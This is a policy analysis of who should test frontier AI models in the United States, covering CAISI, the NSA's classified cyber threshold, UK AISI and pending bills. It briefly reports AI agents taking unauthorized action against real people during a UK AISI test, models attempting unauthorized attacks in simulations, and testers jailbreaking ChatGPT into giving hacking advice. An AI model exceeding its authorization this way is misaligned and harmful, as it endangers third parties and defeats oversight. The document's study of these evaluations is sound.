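Khanna asked Lutnick to justify, by 1 September, both departures and the halt to CAISI's reports. His letter also shows that the halt was incomplete. In July, CAISI and UK AISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda, which Trump had directed it to study in his AI Action Plan. Even written instructions from the president gave the center's staff little assurance that they could publish their findings.

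### Reporting to the White House

On 8 November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two former government officials who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. It followed the October report of a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. An informal arrangement is harder to check than a formal transfer because no published order sets out who may instruct the staff or on what subjects.

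No law makes CAISI independent, though the Associated Press called it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. Critics feared that the White House could politicize decisions on matters as serious as biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions.

Other people argued that closeness to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point about influence, because White House staff took part in the decisions on Fable and GPT-5.6. A tester with direct access to those officials may be able to warn them sooner than one who has to go through the Commerce Department.

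The argument about money is weaker. Congress sets the center's budget, and the administration had asked for a large increase for fiscal 2027 before the October plan became public. Lawmakers who distrust the White House may also be less willing to pay for a unit it controls.

Influence of this kind depends on particular people staying in favor. The October plan had the three officials reporting to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, but by 20 November Cairncross had lost his post. Stephen Miller, one of Trump's closest aides, had reportedly pushed for his removal, arguing that he lacked the credentials for the job, according to Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*. If CAISI's staff had been working in the White House under Cairncross, a Senate-confirmed director, they would have lost their director after about five weeks.

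### Dismissals at the NSA

The security agencies have had no more protection. In April 2025 Trump fired General Timothy Haugh, who had directed the NSA for just over a year, and Haugh's civilian deputy, Wendy Noble, was removed too. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the dismissals came hours after the White House forced out several National Security Council staff members. Laura Loomer, a right-wing activist who had met Trump that week, wrote that Haugh and Noble had been disloyal to him. Senator Mark Warner called it "astonishing" that the president would fire the agency's "nonpartisan, experienced leader".

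Rudd, who now has the power to label models, took over an agency whose last permanent director lost his job this way. That doesn't mean he would alter a test result. But if he thought a favored company's model belonged over the threshold, he would have to weigh the risk to his career of saying so, and the classified process would hide it if he gave in.

The president can also dismiss the Director of National Intelligence at will. Tulsi Gabbard left that post in May 2026 to support her husband, who had a rare bone cancer, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard resigns as director of national intelligence* (2026). Her departure, though not a sign of political pressure, let Trump choose a new head for an office that Cairncross's staff wanted to put in charge of testing.

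These cases make it hard to claim that putting the overseer in a civilian agency protects its independence. CAISI lost its directors faster than the NSA did, and White House officials controlled its publications. The NSA may be harder to pressure in some respects, since it has thousands of career staff, a legal charter and powerful allies in Congress. But pressure on CAISI soon became public, and reporters learned of Burns's removal within days. Pressure on an NSA tester to change a classified score could stay secret for decades. Publicity didn't restore CAISI's independence, but it gave Congress information it could act on.

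### What a statute would add

The Brennan Center argues that only Congress can establish and fund an independent authority to test, and perhaps license, advanced models. A statute would keep a president from abolishing CAISI by order. It could also give CAISI duties that outlast any one director, such as publishing its results or reporting to named committees. An inspector general or a judge would then have a rule to apply if a White House aide told CAISI's staff to ignore those duties.

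A statute would not by itself protect the center's leaders or budget. CISA has a statute, but the Trump administration forced out nearly all its senior career officials and then proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget, according to the Brennan Center.

Senate confirmation is also weak protection. Susan Monarez, the first director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who needed Senate confirmation, lost her job in August 2025 after less than a month. A White House spokesman said she wasn't "aligned with" Trump's agenda, while her lawyers said she had stood up for science (Michigan Public, 2025).

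Congress could go further and allow the president to dismiss CAISI's director only for misconduct or neglect, but the courts might strike this down. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the same protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, who had wide powers to make and enforce rules. The decision left some room to protect lower-ranking officials with narrow duties and no power to make policy. A director who only measured models and published the scores would fit that exception better than one who could block a release. Keeping measurement separate from the release decision therefore has a legal advantage as well as a practical one.

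A fixed term would offer only limited protection against dismissal. FBI directors have ten-year terms, but President Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017 after less than four years. Requiring that Congress receive written reasons before a dismissal would at least make a repeat of the Burns affair slower and more embarrassing, though Trump ignored a similar rule when he removed the inspectors general.

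### What the new Democratic majorities have promised

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The new Congress meets in January. Until then, Khanna and other Democrats can only ask officials for answers. Once they hold committee majorities, they can issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony. Senator Ed Markey has suggested that the paperwork will be extensive.

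Besides testing, Democrats and outside groups want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, how federal agencies use AI for surveillance, and why the Commerce Department approved exports of advanced chips to China. House Democrats are already investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. That investigation bears directly on whether Commerce can house CAISI neutrally.

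Democrats disagree about which committee should do the work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, had declined to rule out a select committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdiction. Senator Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both houses. He lost the 1 December contest for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position.

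A joint or select committee with cleared staff could compare the NSA's classified results with CAISI's. The existing committees are poorly arranged to do this. If the current division stays, the intelligence committees will question Rudd and the science committees will question Raman, so each may hear only one side of a dispute over the same model.

House members from both parties have also founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. If a serious AI failure occurs, the caucus plans to gather information from its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. A caucus cannot issue subpoenas, so it will depend on those contacts being willing to talk.

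Passing new laws will be harder than holding hearings. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans, including Senator Budd and Representative Obernolte, have already supported CAISI, but supporting its research is easier than voting to override Trump.

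## How Britain and other governments divide the work

In 2023, British ministers set up a new research body to test AI models, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They did so without a statute, and hired its staff from AI companies, universities and the intelligence services. They chose a new body over GCHQ, a signals intelligence agency that does much the same work as the NSA, and the National Physical Laboratory, a measurement laboratory that resembles NIST. Americans are still arguing over which of these two kinds of body should do the work, and Congress has yet to decide by law.

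### Who does what in Britain

The institute began as the AI Safety Institute in a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). The minister's *Letter AI Security Institute* separated the institute's work from the government's efforts against bias and discrimination. Britain's main tester, like CAISI, therefore leaves most everyday harms to others.

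According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT in July 2026 and moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. UK AISI is still a civilian body, but it is now much closer to the prime minister.

| Task | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring capability | UK AISI | CAISI, and the NSA for classified cyber tests |
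| Writing test methods | UK AISI | NIST |
| Setting a threshold | No public threshold | NSA director, for hacking |
| Deciding on release | Developers | Developers, under pressure from officials |
| Telling the public | UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre | NIST for methods; CAISI's results mostly halted |
| Responding to incidents | National Cyber Security Centre and a planned new unit | CISA and other agencies |

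The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the part of GCHQ that deals with the public. It opened in 2016 to advise companies, hospitals and other organizations on defending their computers, and it helps them after serious attacks. UK AISI assesses what AI models can do. The two have published joint work on how defenders can use frontier models.

Testers outside GCHQ can still use some secret intelligence. Britain's security minister said in April 2026 that the government holds "sovereign classified intelligence" that industry cannot replicate (UK government, *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*). Civilian officials can get clearance to see such material. UK AISI has also recruited from GCHQ. Adam Beaumont, who became UK AISI's interim director in 2025, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). Nobody has published how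 much intelligence reaches the testers.

GCHQ has the same conflict of interest as the NSA because it also breaks into foreign networks. Under rules it published in 2018, a committee chaired by the NCSC's chief executive considers the hardest decisions about whether to disclose a software flaw. The conflict could grow because GCHQ may soon know about many more flaws. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the October budget gave £70 million for a center at the NCSC to help find weaknesses in the nation's computers. But in Britain, the people who measure a model's hacking ability work for a different organization from the people who might want to hack with it. Executive Order 14409 has no such separation for its cyber threshold.

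UK AISI has no power to block a model. A minister told Parliament in April that its role is to build evidence for government decisions, and that Britain prefers to regulate AI "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For example, a bank's regulator would deal with the bank's use of a model. In an exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, Labour MP Anneliese Dodds objected that the institute's tests before release had not stopped Elon Musk's Grok from producing more than three million sexualized images. The government pointed to new powers over illegal content from chatbots. Dodds's example shows that a test can do little if the developer is free to ignore the result, though it is unclear whether UK AISI had tested for that abuse.

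In late November the institute's directors gave Burnham their view of the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They warned that existing safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will work on much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham had the letter published and asked companies to be open and to work with the institute, but did not require them to.

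### Openness, including about its own mistakes

UK AISI publishes its methods and results, and has reported a failure of its own. During a routine hacking test in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. UK AISI disclosed the incident, described the security changes it was making, and in October published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted one of the attacks. A spy agency with long experience of isolating dangerous software might have contained the agents better, but it would have been much less likely to tell the public about the failure.

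The institute's openness has limits. Britain's Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover GCHQ, and it exempts information that GCHQ supplies to other public bodies. The more UK AISI relies on GCHQ, the less outsiders can obtain from the institute. Byrne (2026) complained in September, in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that a House of Commons committee had asked in July to meet the institute, waited almost two months for an answer, and then received a date when its members were away.

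### Money and staff

According to DSIT's spending plans (2025), UK AISI's budget was £66 million in the year to March 2026 and is now £60 million a year until 2030. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, over three times CAISI's total by Transformer's count, and priority access to the government's AI supercomputers.

News reports differ on how much better funded the British institute is than CAISI. Transformer put its funding at almost six times CAISI's, while an Associated Press story carried by ABC News put it at about eight times. Both are right on their own assumptions. At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, £66 million is about $89 million, which is 5.9 times the $15 million CAISI had including its loan. This year's £60 million is about $81 million, or eight times CAISI's regular $10 million. Eight times is the better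 current figure because the loan has run out.

The funding gap between UK AISI and CAISI will probably widen. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised UK AISI another £120 million, partly to develop technical standards, but gave no period for spending it. If the institute spread the money over three years, its total budget would be about £100 million a year, or 13 times CAISI's $10 million.

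### What UK AISI's tests found

UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, according to Satariano and Mozur's *مختبر بريطاني متطور يرصد المخاطر الكامنة في الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic version of a New York Times report. Six days after Anthropic announced the model, the institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reported significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Two days later, ministers cited the tests in their *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026). The government's public warning to British companies about an American model was therefore based on tests by civilians.

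UK AISI then compared Mythos with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 95 hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 percent of the time on average, Mythos 68.6 percent and the older GPT-5.4 52.4 percent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July. CAISI (2026) published the results a week after the model's release and four days before the date by which its Chinese developer, Moonshot, planned to let anyone download it.

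The testers first tried Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and measured how far it got toward a working attack on each. The levels ranged from reaching the faulty code to making the browser run the attacker's own program. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. But it never reached the highest level, which the leading models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

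The testers then gave Kimi K3 a foothold in a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Taking over the network required 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most successful models finished it in six and seven.

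Ten attempts is a small sample. A model that succeeds 30 percent of the time on average has about a 15 percent chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts. The test also capped how much text the model could process, and UK AISI has found that raising such caps changes the measured ability of AI agents. The simulated network had no defenders and had a route deliberately built in for the attacker. Outsiders know about these weaknesses because the two institutes published them. The weaknesses affect the estimate of what Kimi K3 could do to a real company more than they affect the comparison between models.

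UK AISI also attacks models' safeguards before release and reports its findings to the developers. According to Satariano and Mozur, it found serious weaknesses in every leading model it tested, and took about six hours to get the latest version of ChatGPT to give hacking advice. Transformer noticed that developers credit the institute with several such discoveries in their system cards, the reports they publish on their own models. Developers choose what to include, but they have little reason to invent embarrassing findings by an outside tester.

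### The European Union and other governments

The European Union began with a law. Its AI Act of 2024 put the most capable models under the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's civilian executive. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

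The EU's threshold is based on the amount of computing used in training, so a developer can work out beforehand whether its model will cross it, which is impossible with a classified threshold. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger, and it doesn't directly measure whether a model can hack. The EU also had no equivalent of the NSA to consider for overseeing AI models, because its treaties leave national security to the member states.

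The EU's legal powers did not get it access to Anthropic's Mythos model in April, because the Commission could not yet enforce the rules for such models and Anthropic had not put Mythos on general sale. UK AISI had no legal power but did have a working relationship with the company. A right to inspect products on the market doesn't by itself give a government early access to a model that a company is holding back.

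Canada divides the work much as Britain does. Its AI Safety Institute, which opened in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, is part of the civilian innovation department, while its national cyber center is part of the country's signals intelligence agency. Japan put its institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry that also certifies the security of computer products. The defense ministry, the police and national security officials help steer the institute. Neither country's institute can stop the release of a model, and Japan's 2025 AI law contains no fines.

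China has both a public test and a strong legal power. Under rules from 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before it offers the public an AI service that could influence opinion. A national standard requires the company to have at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a forbidden list. Publishing a threshold lets people see what a government is testing for, but it doesn't make the test a good one. In China, the forbidden content includes challenges to the political system, so the test partly measures obedience to the Communist Party.

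### Would other countries trust a spy agency's tests?

Commerce officials reportedly argued in May that other countries would see tests run by American spies as a weapon, and Hickok expected few foreign governments to trust a certificate from the NSA. Two earlier cases provide a partial check on these predictions.

Allies have accepted certificates from the NSA for decades under the Common Criteria, an arrangement in which about 30 countries recognize one another's security certificates for products such as firewalls. The NSA runs the American scheme, and Canada's signals intelligence agency runs the Canadian one. But private laboratories do the testing, and anyone can read the criteria. Since 2014 the members have also mostly limited automatic recognition to fairly basic levels of testing or to requirements they wrote together. Foreign governments therefore don't have to rely very much on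 the NSA's own judgment.

Allies were less willing to trust the NSA when it would not explain itself. The agency designed two ciphers for small devices, Simon and Speck, and asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt them. Reuters reported in 2017 that experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel feared the agency was promoting ciphers it knew how to break. They remembered Dual_EC and complained that the NSA had not fully justified the design of the new ciphers. ISO dropped both from the proposed standard in 2018, although nobody had shown that either was weak.

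The classified AI benchmark is more like the second case, because foreign officials could not see the questions or the threshold. Close intelligence partners might get a private briefing, but a hospital in Brazil would not. Customers can also react to suspicion. In 2014, after the Snowden leaks, the German government ended a contract with the American telephone company Verizon, citing concern about spying. Verizon carried German officials' communications, which are more sensitive than a test result, so the episode is weaker evidence about AI.

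Governments now cooperate on AI largely through civilian institutes. UK AISI has agreed to share findings and exchange staff with Australia's new institute, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. It also belongs to an international network that develops common methods of evaluation. In November Burnham offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. These arrangements show that governments will work with a civilian tester, but not that they would refuse to work with a spy agency, since no government is publicly known to have been asked to rely on the NSA's benchmark.

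Allies may worry more about who controls access to advanced models than about who tests them. In June the US Commerce Department, a civilian body, imposed export controls on these models. In July a committee of British MPs concluded that the restrictions showed that even allies could cut Britain off, according to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026).

### What Britain's example can show

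UK AISI has a better public record than CAISI, but it also has about eight times the money and a government that wants it to publish, so this comparison can't show how much its place in government matters. It does show that a civilian body can test hacking ability well and get unreleased models from American companies without the legal power to demand them. But UK AISI works with GCHQ and has hired from it, so its record can't show that such a body would do as well without a spy agency's help.

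The institute's move in July 2026 is a slightly better test, since the same organization moved within government. Like CAISI, it moved closer to the head of government. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave during random reorganizations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, stepped back in September for personal reasons. Yet the institute kept publishing, including a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. CAISI had stopped publishing most of its results while it was still inside the Commerce Department. Four months is a short trial, and no statute requires UK AISI to publish, so a less sympathetic prime minister could stop it from publishing as easily as the White House stopped CAISI.

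## Ways to share the work between security and standards bodies

In October 2024, the United States tried something like Britain's arrangement, in which a civilian tester draws on a spy agency's knowledge, but has since dropped much of it. Legislators, researchers and companies have proposed replacements, which differ mainly in who measures a model, who sets the threshold and whether anyone can stop a release.

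### The 2024 division by type of danger

President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 assigned testing for each danger to the agency that knew most about it. The AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, became the developers' main contact for voluntary testing. The NSA was to develop classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks, and the Energy Department was to do the same for nuclear weapons. No agency had a clear lead on chemical and biological weapons, so Energy, Homeland Security and the institute were to plan those tests together. A month later the institute set up the TRAINS taskforce to coordinate the experts.

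This arrangement suits how knowledge is spread across the government. A developer deals with one office, and the NSA's secrets stay with people cleared to see them. But the memorandum didn't settle who would weigh the results together. If the NSA thought a model dangerous and CAISI's scientists disagreed, neither view took precedence, and neither agency could delay the release.

The memorandum also depended on the president's support. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 replaced "a Biden-era directive" in June 2026. That directive was almost certainly the 2024 memorandum, so the written division of work is gone.

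Some of the practice survives, since experts from other agencies can still join CAISI's tests through TRAINS under the May agreements that Edwards described. But Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that the White House later told CAISI to stay out of even interagency meetings. That ban had presumably eased by October, when CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued joint guidance. TRAINS now depends on habit and goodwill, and the White House can interrupt it at any time.

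### The NSA in charge, with outside checks

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published a plan by Mingyan Liu that would keep the NSA director's power over the label but add checks. Liu objects that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

Under Liu's plan, the defense department would appoint federally funded research centers as assessors. Universities and nonprofits run these centers for the government under long-term contracts that restrict outside work, so the centers don't depend on fees from developers. An assessor would examine the model, but officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. A power company could then see whether it qualified for early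 access and object if officials passed it over.

The plan's main advantage is that it could start quickly, because it needs no new law and the centers are already equipped for classified work. Its weakness is that the assessors would be independent of the developers but not of the security agencies. The NSA sponsors one of Liu's four candidates, a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and the other three work under defense contracts.

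The centers may also need time to learn the work. Another proposal from the federation, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, notes that the Software Engineering Institute, also on Liu's list, focuses on defense applications rather than comprehensive evaluation of frontier models. Liu concedes that an assessor would add time and cost but considers both manageable. The executive order's 30 days of government access begin only after a model has the label, so the assessor's work would take additional time.

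Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would strengthen the NSA instead. Their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model.

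Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace such reviews. The bill covers biological weapons, which the executive order's benchmark leaves out, but it assigns responsibility for them to an agency with no special knowledge of biology.

### A testing center founded by Congress

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act in June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0. The version prepared for that vote, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST. The center's name would change again, but its abbreviation would still be CAISI.

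The center could make voluntary agreements with developers and run classified or unclassified tests for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It would have 180 days to work with the Director of National Intelligence, CISA and the president's science office on a definition of the AI systems it covers, and to publish it. Its director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. A law would therefore guarantee CAISI a place in the discussions that the White House shut it out of in 2026.

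The bill also has large gaps. It gives CAISI no regulatory power and says only that the director "may" publish evaluations, so a White House aide who wanted to halt publication again could legally ask the director not to publish. The whole section would expire after five years.

Money is another limit. The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice CAISI's regular funding. Transformer reported that a House rule capped the sum and stopped attempts to raise it. The bill would let the center hire up to 15 experts at salaries as high as the vice president's. But according to the federation's laboratory proposal, senior AI researchers in industry often earn at least five times the pay cap for most federal workers.

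Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had proposed a more ambitious plan on 4 June in a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. It would also move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors.

Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the draft would also override state laws on AI model development for three years. Transformer thought this provision left the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, because most Democrats found it too broad. The sponsors never introduced the full draft and instead tried to pass parts of it separately.

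As of early December neither house had passed any of these bills, and they will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. The same committee approved an earlier, similar bill, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google endorsed, but it never became law.

### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June, the day Trump signed the executive order. It would make CAISI the government's main evaluator and eventually require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI test before release. Other agencies would have to lend staff and data, and CAISI would get access to classified computers. CAISI could recommend fixes but could not block a model. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response.

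Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, supported the idea. In a comment reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, he argued that mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency is the way to keep evaluation from becoming a licensing regime. But in June, CAISI's own department took Anthropic's models off the market, which counts against his argument. A civilian tester prevents licensing only if the law also limits what its department can do.

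OpenAI has an obvious interest in the outcome. Its plan would replace state laws on frontier risks with one set of national rules and give the company a tester that couldn't block its products. If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. But OpenAI could no longer decline a test, and it would have to publish results that might embarrass it.

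The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique with the same title, points out that the test would bind companies only as far as CAISI could carry it out. Gold put the center's staff at roughly 30. The institute also warns that Congress could cancel state laws at once, while the test methods meant to replace them might take years to develop. It contrasts the plan with one that Anthropic published eight days later, which would let the government block or reverse releases that fail a test.

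### A new home for CAISI

Lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Energy, Defense or State Department, according to Transformer. Energy is the most plausible of the three because it can already run classified tests and, unlike the NSA, has no stock of secret software flaws to protect.

However, the Energy Department has its own conflict of interest, because it works with AI companies on supercomputing and uses their models. It would also have to rely on the NSA for knowledge of hacking. A move might set a 30-person unit back several months and cause some of its staff to leave, and the unit might lose NIST's open way of working.

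A fully separate agency would avoid Commerce's interest in exports, but no current bill would create one. The AI Security and Innovation Act lets the commerce secretary study whether CAISI should move elsewhere in the department or become an agency within it. The secretary doesn't have to order the study, and might lose control of the center as a result of it.

The federation has proposed enlarging CAISI where it is. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes a "CAISI+" with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, then $67 million to $155 million a year. Its director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks.

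Much of the setup cost would go toward security. The center would need only about 128 to 512 advanced processors, whereas xAI has trained models on a cluster of 200,000. But some tests require a copy of the model, which foreign spies would want to steal, so the most sensitive machines would have to stay off the internet and withstand attacks by governments.

Under the federation's laboratory proposal, Commerce would instead sponsor a new federally funded research center. The center could pay more than the civil service and would not depend on defense contracts, but recent centers have taken about 18 months to establish.

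### Private auditors and emergency orders

Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of their June draft into the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced on 23 July. The act would leave most of the checking to private "independent verification organizations" licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill does not mention CAISI or the NSA.

The rules would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer would need a licensed auditor if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The auditor would judge whether the company's safeguards kept catastrophic risk acceptably low, meaning the model's expected benefits outweighed its risk of causing a catastrophe. The auditor would report to the company and the Under Secretary at least every six months,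 and the company would publish a redacted version.

Fathom, an organization that promotes auditing by licensed private firms, argues that competing auditors can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law. The government could revoke the license of an auditor that did poor work. Using private auditors would also ease the shortage of federal testers, because private firms can pay market salaries.

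The main weakness is that each developer would choose its own auditor, and an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks selling risky securities paid for the ratings. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and an annual review of auditors' independence by the Government Accountability Office. But the government also needs people who can tell a good auditor from a bad one, and the bill doesn't give the Under Secretary any of CAISI's testers.

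The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have a year from the first suitable license to hire an auditor. If both steps took all the time allowed, the auditing duty would not begin until about 18 months after the bill became law.

The threshold is also flawed because the Under Secretary could raise it above 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computation, the rules would not cover those models.

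The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a danger of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. To extend the suspension, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written reasons. That order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court.

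No other official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit would have made it harder for officials to improvise as they did in June 2026, but it would not have guaranteed a prompt court review. The block on Anthropic's Fable lasted 18 days, and courts generally couldn't review a provisional order before it became final. Officials could also claim another ground, such as keeping a model away from foreign spies.

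The bill's future is uncertain. Trahan is revising it and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would require disclosures and audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

### One model under three arrangements

Suppose that the invented company Larkfield is about to release a model called Osprey. Tests turn up three things:

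- Osprey takes over a simulated company network in eight of ten attempts.
- Nine of 20 beginners complete a biology planning exercise with Osprey's help, against five of 20 without it.
- Osprey sometimes gives online shoppers the wrong deadline for returning goods.

The hacking result is clearly serious. The biological result is hard to read because the groups are so small. The difference is 20 percentage points, but its 95 percent margin of error is

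1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55/20 + 0.25 × 0.75/20) ≈ 0.29, or 29 points.

The true effect could therefore be anything from a slight hindrance to a huge help. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, the margin would shrink to 13 points, and it would be fairly clear that Osprey helps.

The table compares the 2024 memorandum, the present order with the federation's checks, and the AI Security and Innovation Act. It assumes that Larkfield cooperates.

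| | 2024 memorandum | NSA with outside checks | AI Security and Innovation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests hacking | NSA | A research center, for the NSA | CAISI |
| Who tests biological help | CAISI, Energy and Homeland Security | Nobody under the order | CAISI |
| Who applies a special label | Nobody | NSA director | Nobody; CAISI defines which systems it covers |
| Who decides on release | Larkfield | Larkfield | Larkfield |
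| What the government must publish | Nothing about Osprey | Criteria for trusted partners | CAISI's definition of covered systems |

Under the 2024 memorandum, the NSA finds the hacking problem and CAISI tells Larkfield whatever it can share. CAISI and its partners can ask for a larger biological study, but Larkfield doesn't have to wait for it. The public might still learn something, as it did in late 2024, when CAISI (then called the US AI Safety Institute) and its British counterpart voluntarily published tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

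With the NSA in charge and the federation's checks in place, a laboratory such as MIT Lincoln runs the classified benchmark and the NSA director labels Osprey. Banks and utilities that meet NIST's published criteria can get Osprey early, but the public never sees its score. CAISI might find the biological result under its own agreement with Larkfield, but that result couldn't count toward a threshold that covers only hacking.

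Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the same staff see both results, so they can check whether one weakness in Osprey's safeguards allows both kinds of dangerous help. The director can take the findings to the National Security Council. The director may also publish them, but needs Larkfield's consent to reveal information the company supplied.

The act also forbids any government to use that information to regulate the company's related activities. The ban would encourage Larkfield to be frank with CAISI, but it might keep the commerce secretary from using CAISI's findings to suspend Osprey under the FRONTIER Act. Congress would have to reconcile the two bills before passing both.

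No arrangement makes anyone responsible for the shopping error before release. That is reasonable for a minor fault, which the Federal Trade Commission could deal with later if it misled customers. An *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), offered in committee by Representative Valerie Foushee, would have CAISI look at child safety but not mistakes about returns.

### Delay, duplicated tests and gaps

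The 2024 division uses skills better because it leaves each secret with people who understand it. A CAISI established by law could do as well only if other agencies helped. The House bill requires CAISI to consult them but doesn't require them to lend staff, so OpenAI's idea of making them provide staff and data would be worth adding.

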